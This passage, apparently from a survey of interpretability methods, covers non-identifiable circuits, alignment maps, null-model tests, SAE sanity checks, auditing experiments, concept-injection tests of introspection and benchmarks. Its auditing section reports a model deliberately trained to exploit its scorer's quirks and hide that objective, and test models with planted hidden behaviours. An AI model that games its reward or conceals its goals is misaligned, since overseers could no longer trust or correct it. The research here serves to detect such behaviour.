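The same neuron can have two interpretations, depending on the cut-off above which its activation counts as true. Suppose a neuron computes A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. It computes "A or B" if the cut-off is 0.5 and "A and B" if the cut-off is 1.5. In one XOR network, a neuron could be read as "not both" with one cut-off and as "neither" with another.

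Some of the 45,702 explanations were counted only because of the search's rules. The search accepted every circuit that worked, even if a smaller circuit inside it also worked. It also required each neuron to be either true or false, although "counts the ones" describes the neuron in my example better than either gate does. Stricter rules would lower the total, but to identify a single explanation they would have to eliminate all the others.

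As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so if the whole network has any valid circuits, it has at least that many.

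Nobody can run such a search on a whole language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, instead tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that involve an intermediate step. For example, one question about *The Lion King* leads first to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the intermediate step usually made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Among the questions where this worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the change for 3 of 10 in a Qwen model, 7 of 10 in a Llama model and 7 of 8 in a Gemma model.

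This failure is milder than the one in the XOR networks. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so one can say that all 12 push towards "Simba" and that several combinations push hard enough. Consistent with this, alternatives were more common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "slightly" after seeing some of the results.

### Why unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

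The rotation that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns is one kind of *alignment map*, which is any invertible function that rewrites activations in new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every such function is allowed, a network fits any algorithm for its task perfectly. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
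- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it already agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

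These conditions are not very restrictive. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The third can fail in some language models but seems to hold in practice.

The proof constructs a map that itself performs the algorithm's computation. Suppose a network adds a, b and c, and we want to show that it computes b + c first. Each activation belongs to only one input, so the map can use a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (3, 5, 1), we replace the base's coordinate for b + c with the source's. That coordinate now identifies (3, 5, 1), while the others still identify (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activation that isn't already assigned.

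Our hypothesis predicts an output of 1 + 6 = 7, so we choose an activation from which the network outputs 7. Someone who thinks the network computes a + b first predicts 8 + 3 = 11, and can build another map that makes the network output 11. Both hypotheses get a perfect score, whatever the network actually does. There are always enough suitable activations to give each combination a different one, so the map stays invertible.

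Philosophers encountered a version of this problem much earlier. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount early proposals that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping makes the system's changes of state match the computation's. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. David Chalmers responded by requiring the causal relations among the system's parts to match as well. The theorem shows that a causal requirement rules out little if researchers can use any map to choose the parts.

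### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem applies to networks of any size, but it only proves that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made of invertible neural networks.

They began with the small network that compares two pairs of objects. Rotations fitted the natural algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the variables are no longer there, but the difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. A copy of the network with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of over 80%. One algorithm, which stores the first object itself, stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because those maps were not powerful enough.

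They then tested indirect object identification (IOI) in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm's one variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained model fails the fifth assumption. The map must have supplied the computation that the model lacked. A later section covers other tests on random networks, including the argument named after a brain scan of a dead salmon.

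The complexity of the map needed to score well still seems informative about the model. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map scored close to 100% throughout training, but simpler nonlinear maps reached a perfect score only as training went on. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Intuitively, this suggests that the trained model stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they can't justify it formally.

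When the training and test sentences used different names, the maps had low accuracy on the test sentences. A perfect score on familiar names is therefore weak evidence. Researchers can test a map on new names without settling which maps are legitimate.

### Allowing only linear maps

Researchers could allow only rotations or other linear maps, so that the map itself can't compute the algorithm. But they may then miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Studies have reported nonlinear storage of syntax in language models and of sequences in recurrent networks.

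Linear maps can also produce false alignments, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show with a deliberately absurd hypothesis: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "the woman are". Suppose that a layer has one coordinate g for gender (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine), which nothing later in the network uses, and another coordinate s that controls the verb (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). Consider the linear map

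u = g, w = s − g

A sentence about a man has g = −1 and s = −1, so u = −1 and w = 0. A sentence about a woman has u = 1. If we swap this u into the sentence about the man and convert back to g and s, we get g = 1 and s = w + u = 1. The verb becomes plural, as the hypothesis predicts, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

They call such a combination a *parasite feature*. It resembles the subspace illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, but the direction that changes the output may be one the model normally uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

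They found parasite features in real models too, including one that a researcher could easily have mistaken for a real variable. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations had failed to find a variable for the carried 1. A slightly more flexible linear map seemed to find it. Swapping the variable could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as if there were no carry. But removing its two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. That small drop isn't conclusive, since other components may have compensated. However, the direction that distinguished sums with a carry was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer, which was not true of the corresponding directions in a control test on subject–verb agreement. The same method could also make the carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as addition.

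### Preferring simpler explanations

Choosing the simplest explanation often leaves several candidates, because "simplest" has more than one meaning. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a toy network of six components that compute

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, 0

where ⊕ means XOR. The network combines all six with XOR, and everything cancels except x₂. The first component alone gives the right output. So do the second and fourth together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither of these two can be dropped. Two circuits can therefore have no superfluous parts and no parts in common.

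Choosing the circuit with the fewest components doesn't always leave a single explanation. Here it selects the first component alone, but a network with another copy of that component would produce a tie, and the real network runs all six anyway. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity wasn't enough to identify a single explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. With alignment maps, someone would have to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. Researchers argued about the same trade-off for probes without settling it.

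### Demanding richer interventions

The theorem for unrestricted maps still applies when researchers run more swaps of the usual kind, because it already covers swaps of several variables at once and swaps whose source run was itself altered. Other kinds of test can still expose a bad explanation, as removing the supposed carry variable did in Llama.

Yavuz gives another example. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the preference. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

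*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) combines restrictions on the map with interventions on several variables and a test for causal influences that the explanation leaves out. These measures require extra work, and according to the paper, they reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't eliminate it. Unusual interventions can also push activations outside their normal range.

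### Accepting several explanations, or asking only for control

Requiring a single correct explanation may be too strict. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly checks whether interpretations are equivalent. The paper also argues that causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, which makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to reason about.

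Accepting several explanations is harmless as long as they have the same implications for everything the researcher wants to do, but the two hypotheses about addition differ on what editing L would do. If L holds a + b, editing L is the way to correct that sum, but if L holds b + c, the same edit will corrupt b + c. A researcher who accepts both hypotheses can rely only on the predictions they share.

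Pragmatists go further and judge an explanation only by whether it predicts and controls behaviour. Wu and colleagues took this position when they defended DAS against the charge of illusion. It leaves open which explanation is true, and some engineering purposes don't require an answer. But control in the tested cases doesn't guarantee control elsewhere, as tests of the IOI maps on new names showed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a test task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. So identifiability still matters to pragmatists, but only where the differences between explanations affect the goal.

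### Conditions that give guarantees

Some theorems do guarantee narrower claims. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates, as when a sparse autoencoder splits one concept into several features. Under certain conditions, existing methods can recover each block as a whole without determining the coordinates inside it. Two trained models may therefore contain the same blocks in different coordinates, and it wasn't clear whether intervening on a block means the same thing in both.

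Every causal abstraction built on the blocks provably survives any invertible change within blocks and any reordering of the coordinates, provided that researchers keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change provably breaks at least one abstraction. For instance, suppose x₁ and x₂ are separate concepts, each 0 or 1, and a new representation stores x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂ instead. Setting x₁ to 0 now requires copying the second coordinate into the first, rather than fixing one coordinate at a constant.

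The practical advice is to intervene on whole blocks rather than on single coordinates inside them. The theorem is general, but it assumes that each concept has exactly one block, and it doesn't determine which algorithm connects the concepts. The only experiment is small and uses artificial data.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan can guarantee that a circuit is faithful and meets a form of minimality. Besides the robustness to patching described earlier, they can certify that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in a small neighbourhood. Circuits found by ordinary sampling passed this test in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the image dataset. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling. These were small vision networks, and current verification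 tools can't handle the largest models.

Their guarantee of minimality depends on *monotonicity*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If monotonicity holds, removing components one at a time leads to a circuit from which no group of components can be removed while keeping it faithful. The toy network with six components is not monotonic under exact agreement, because the first component is faithful alone but adding the second makes the circuit unfaithful.

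Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the circuit is certified for both inputs and patched values, the patched values cover at least the same range of inputs, and any activations that can occur separately can also occur together. The last condition is strict enough to exclude activations that fill a disc, as in the example by Grant and colleagues. Even when all the conditions hold, another circuit with no unnecessary parts may pass the same tests.

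## Tests on random networks and on models with known answers

Mathematicians can prove guarantees only for small networks or under narrow conditions. For larger models, researchers can test a method on cases where they already know the answer. A *null model*, such as a network with random weights, lacks the mechanism being sought, so if a method detects it there, the result is a false discovery. Researchers can also build a model with a chosen mechanism and check whether the method finds it. A method needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that never finds anything would pass the first and one that confirms every hypothesis would pass the second.

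### A dead salmon and a random language model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content. The analysis tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 positive results.

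*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, but the researchers don't expect them to survive a correction for the number of tests.

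They also trained a linear probe to predict the sentiment, and it did better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this result, because the probe is detecting real information about the input. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a word like "terrible" can still leave a recognisable trace. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network works out the sentiment.

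The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or comes from running many tests without a correction.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: for example, a probe shows that information is present, and the researcher claims that the network computes it.

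The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a network in which two nodes, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every normal output, and so does a circuit with only B. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, which predicts 0 when the network outputs 1. Enough interventions of this kind rule out every circuit except the one with both nodes. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

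### Comparing a result with random networks

The proposed remedy for false discoveries is a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network, which gives a score T, and to N random versions of it. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (N + 1)

If none of 20 random networks reaches T, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to pass the 5% threshold.

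The researchers ran this test on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on random networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. Here the random versions kept the trained word vectors, which already explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers increased it slightly. The last trained layers passed the test easily, but most of the apparent map of the world was in the word vectors before any layer ran.

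A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. The test only measures whether training added anything the probe can detect, and it can miss a small addition. For sentiment, the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers but never became significant.

The choice of null model also determines what the comparison tests. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters. Keeping the word vectors, as in the third task, tests whether the layers add anything to them. Randomising one block of layers tests that block's contribution.

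Random networks are a poor comparison for many circuit studies because they can't do the task. GPT-2 with random weights has no consistent preference for "Mary" over "John", so there is no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. Nonlinear alignment maps could score perfectly on untrained models, but only because the maps supplied the missing computation. Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the same trained model is a more demanding test.

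### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. A language model described each feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated it. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

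As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. Features from this version scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring method does not give high scores to just any features.

One possible reason for the high scores is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few concept directions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

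z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

which is again a sum of a few directions. An SAE can recover these directions, and a description such as "active on the word *bread*" may be perfectly accurate. It is then a true description of a random network, but not of anything the network learned. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks sometimes even made their inputs look sparser.

Heap's group also found a difference between trained and random models that doesn't show up in the average scores. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers therefore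 claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have learned something from a trained model, not that they learn nothing from one. The paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, could be read as making a stronger claim.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-2 and suggests another check. Features from the random network scored high but did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. Requiring features to reappear would catch this false positive, but it would also reject most transcoder features from trained models, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that few features other than neuron features reappear. In one of their Gemma transcoders, the directions that the non-neuron features read still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their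 random starting values after training, compared with about 0 for neuron features. So the random start strongly influences which features a transcoder learns, even on a trained model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They fixed either the directions that features write or the directions that they read at random values. In a milder version, the writing directions could move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting values. They compared these restricted SAEs with fully trained ones on Gemma and Llama models:

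| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score for feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The tests clearly can't show that an SAE has found the right directions. But the milder version is less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which gives a vector of length 1 a learned component of up to 0.6. An SAE can still learn a lot by adjusting 73,728 features in this way.

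Other methods have done better on null models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the individual dimensions of a model's activations, without training an SAE. Its average score was 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random copies. In the random Qwen and Gemma models, none of 175 features reached the cut-off of 0.75. In the random Mistral model, 11 did, which the paper attributes to similarities between word vectors that survive the random layers. SAEs can also pass on other kinds of data. Heap's group cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random models.

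### Testing a circuit against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better on any given prompt. If the circuit does better on only 35 of 100 prompts, it probably fails, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.
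- *Independence*: if the circuit does all the work, removing it should leave a remainder whose performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should noticeably change its performance. Checking many connections raises the dead salmon's problem again, so the test needs a correction for their number.

A circuit that is far too confident on half the prompts and not nearly confident enough on the other half would pass the equivalence test, and so would almost any circuit if there are only a few prompts. The independence test is very strict, because a damaged model may still do well on the same prompts as the intact model for reasons that have little to do with the task.

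Shi's group applied these tests to six published circuits. The circuits hard-coded into a model met the criteria, while circuits that researchers had found in trained models met them to varying degrees. The group also proposed more lenient tests that compare a circuit with randomly chosen circuits. These tests address the weakness of using random networks for comparison.

### Why repeated searches find different circuits

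A circuit can pass such tests and still change when someone repeats the search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard examined EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over several points, and found that its circuits varied substantially with the sample of prompts, their wording and the method's settings. Zhang and Wang list this instability among the known failures of attribution patching, along with the errors they measured themselves.

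Suppose two searches each return a circuit of 100 connections, and 60 of those connections appear in both. The circuits contain 140 different connections in total, so they share only 60 of 140, or 43%. Someone who ran just one search would not see this disagreement, and its circuit would have looked like a definite finding.

Such a disagreement has at least two possible causes. If the prompts were too few, the circuits should become more alike as the sample grows. If the network has two pathways that are each sufficient, the search may keep returning one or the other arbitrarily, however many prompts it uses, and a researcher should report both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the analysis on resampled prompts and reporting the uncertainty. This often takes little extra computation because researchers can reuse stored activations. They could, for example, report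 the share of searches in which each connection appeared.

### Transformers with known circuits

To test whether a method recovers the right circuit, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023, compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the sequence "x a x", the answers are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. The compiled model first marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, then uses an attention head to average the marks up to the current position. Each variable has its own direction in the residual stream, so researchers know where each step happens.

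When a model's true circuit is known, the result of a circuit search can be scored against it. If the true circuit has 10 connections and the search returns 12, of which 9 are correct, the search has found 90% of the circuit, and 75% of the connections it returned are correct. Miller and colleagues found that even in these models, which circuit counts as the true one depends on the kind of ablation.

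The main objection to Tracr is that its models are far too tidy. Most of their weights are zero, they have no superposition unless someone adds it, and they contain no backup heads. *InterpBench* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) partly answers this objection with models that learn by gradient descent but are trained to implement a chosen circuit. Swapping a component inside the circuit has to change the output as the algorithm predicts, while swapping one outside has to leave the output the same. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, and one of the models implements a version of the indirect object task. In the benchmark's own comparison, ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the circuits better than plain EAP.

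But this training removes much of what makes real circuits hard to find. It penalises components outside the circuit for affecting the output, so a model can't easily develop a second pathway or the self-repair seen in GPT-2. A method that fails on InterpBench has a serious problem, but success there doesn't show that the method will work on a natural model.

Korznikov's group tested SAEs on artificial activations with known answers instead of activations from a network. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. When all the directions were equally common, one SAE design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Another, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, yet explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, every design found mostly the common ones,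 and even TopK recovered only 43%. Real concepts are probably not random, independent directions, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

### Finding a planted behaviour

An investigator usually wants to find a problem in a model rather than recover a complete circuit. Auditing experiments test whether investigators can find such a problem. One team trains a model to behave in some hidden way, and another team tries to discover that behavior.

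In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the quirks of the program that scored its answers during training. For example, the model had learned that the scorer gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. It also concealed this objective when asked. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while a fourth team that could only send prompts to the model did not. This shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

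A fairer comparison gives the same investigator different tools. Shone and Dunlap's AI auditor found more hidden behaviours when it could steer the model and read its neurons than when it saw only outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that auditors with natural language autoencoders did better on a deliberately misaligned model than auditors without them. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, gave a less favourable result. Its AI investigator did best with tools that only generated varied prompts for the model. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't help the investigator reach the right conclusion.

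All these models were deliberately trained to show their behaviour, and narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that can be read in a model's activations. A tool that examines a model's internals may therefore detect the recent training rather than the behaviour, and a problem that arose gradually in ordinary training might leave no such trace. The training method also affected the results in AuditBench, where models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

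An investigator who knows that every model in a test has a hidden behaviour can keep looking until something turns up, so success rates also need to be compared with results on untouched models. Including these models without telling the investigator which they are would measure how often the investigator wrongly reports a hidden behaviour.

### Concept injection and what models report about themselves

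Researchers can also test a model's reports about its own internal state by changing that state in a known way. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced one such method, *concept injection*, in late 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it. The experimenter adds a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. The prompt doesn't mention bread, and the experimenter knows the right answer. Trials without an injection serve as the null condition.

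A Claude Opus model noticed the injection about one time in five and gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, according to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026). Control trials, in which nothing is injected, are essential because a model that reported an injected thought in 60% of both injected and control trials would show no awareness. *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, a study of open models, therefore counts a model as aware only if it detects injections more often than it raises false alarms.

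A low detection rate may not mean that the information is missing, because developers train many models to deny having inner states. In the same study, removing the model's refusal directions raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar effect from changing the prompt of an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model detected 0.3% of injections when asked a plain question and 39.9% when the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, while the false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The researchers' post *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports similar shifts from incorrect, vague and even poetic prompts, so the model was probably not applying what it had been told about its own workings.

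A model can give the right answer without introspection in several ways. Steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to mention bread in any context, so naming the concept is weak evidence by itself. The injection might also disturb the model enough to make "yes" more likely whatever the question. *Introspection or entropy?* tested this by asking unrelated factual questions during an injection, and concluded that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection. *Latent Introspection* also used control questions, but found smaller shifts on them than on the question about injections. Its model could also partly identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. A general bias towards "yes" wouldn't explain that, although the tendency to talk about the injected concept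 might.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set out two conditions for a convincing test of introspection. The answer must not be available from the input alone, and the model must represent its own state rather than just respond to it. They re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers given only the input did as well. They also found that models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. On this evidence, a model may detect that something is unusual without identifying the cause as internal.

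A reader commenting on the post *skepticism about introspection in llms* proposes the harder task of injecting the concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A general bias towards "yes" would not help the model, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The commenter reports that accuracy increases with model size. But a model could still pick the sentence that seems oddest, so the experiment would need a comparison in which one sentence has odd wording but no injection.

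Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026) reviews a year of this research and repeats the main experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors, including trained denials of mental states, can account for much of what looks like introspection. He doesn't regard the question as settled. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can run injection experiments on, and he argues that those developers now have to show that their models differ from the open ones.

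## Benchmarks that compare methods with each other and with simple baselines

A method can recover a known answer and still do worse than a much simpler method. Benchmarks allow a fair comparison by fixing the models, tasks and scoring. Some compare methods for finding where a model stores a piece of information. Others compare methods for detecting or steering a concept. Prompting is an obvious baseline for these, since a user can, for example, ask a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge without changing its internals.

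### Isolating one attribute

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. Suppose a researcher thinks some part of an activation holds a city's continent. Copying that part of the activation for Tokyo into the activation for Paris should make the model complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia", but the model should still output "French" when asked what language Parisians speak.

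Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a broader benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which now includes RAVEL's questions about cities. The score is IIA, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these percentages for Llama-3.1 8B, at the best layer for each method:

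| What the swap replaces | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Selected entries of the activation | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| A subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS) | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| The same, with a nonlinear function added in training | 89 | 79 | 79 |

Swapping the whole activation scores a little over half because it changes every attribute at once, which is correct for only some questions. SAE features did no better than the raw entries of the activation, which was also the main finding about SAEs when MIB was released.

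The method in the last row, from the only team that entered this part of the shared task, beats ordinary DAS by 6 to 15 points. But Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear maps can find variables that aren't in the model, as Sutter and colleagues had proved. A simple version with one fixed nonlinear function did about as well as one with a small extra network, so the gain doesn't seem to need a very flexible map. Running the same procedure on a copy of Llama with random weights would test for this problem more directly.

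### Finding circuits

MIB's other tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the designers leave out any task that a model can't do well.

No list of correct connections exists for these models, so MIB scores a circuit by its behaviour. It uses the recovery formula from activation patching, with the circuit in place of the patched run and a fully ablated model in place of the corrupted run. The result, f, is 1 if the circuit has the same logit difference as the whole model. Each method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and Mueller and colleagues compute two scores from the curve of f against size. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve,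 and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If f is 1.5 over half the range and 0.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but CMD is 0.5.

When the benchmark launched, the gradient method EAP-IG did best on average. On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching of every connection had the best CMD, at 0.02, against 0.75 for random circuits. On the same task in Qwen, it scored 0.49, worse than the 0.01 scored by a version of EAP-IG, even though EAP-IG only approximates exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they could only run exact patching on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

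After the 2025 shared task, the best CMD scores on IOI are 0.01 to 0.03 in all four models, which leaves little room for improvement. There is more room on the harder set of science questions, where the plain gradient method, EAP, did better than its refinements and has the best score, 0.18.

Averaging the importance scores of several methods gave the best CPR for GPT-2 small on IOI, 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. By this measure, the circuits favoured the right answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the whole model does. The same method also had a CMD of 0.03. The two scores must have come from different sets of circuits, because circuits that closely match the model would have an average near 1. A high CPR therefore shows that a circuit's components help with the task, and only CMD measures how closely the circuit reproduces what the model does. Mueller and colleagues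 separated the two scores because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for both.

### Comparing sparse autoencoders with each other

Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench in 2025 to help researchers choose among SAE designs. It has eight tests and no overall score. Some of the tests check how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions, whether a language model can describe the SAE's features, and whether a few features are enough to detect a concept. Another is a version of RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues ran the tests on more than 200 SAEs, mostly trained on Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M.

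SAE designs that scored better on the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity, did not reliably do better on the practical tests. The Matryoshka SAE scored slightly worse on the usual measures but clearly better at keeping concepts separate, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. These rankings can help in choosing an SAE, but a high rank doesn't prove that its features are valid, since the largely random SAEs built by Korznikov's group did almost as well on similar tests.

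### Prompting as the baseline

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models mention a topic, such as yoga, coffee or San Francisco, while continuing open-ended prompts. Their *intervention success rate* is the share of outputs that contain the topic word. An output that only repeats "yoga" would count as a success, so they also had a Llama model rate each output for coherence.

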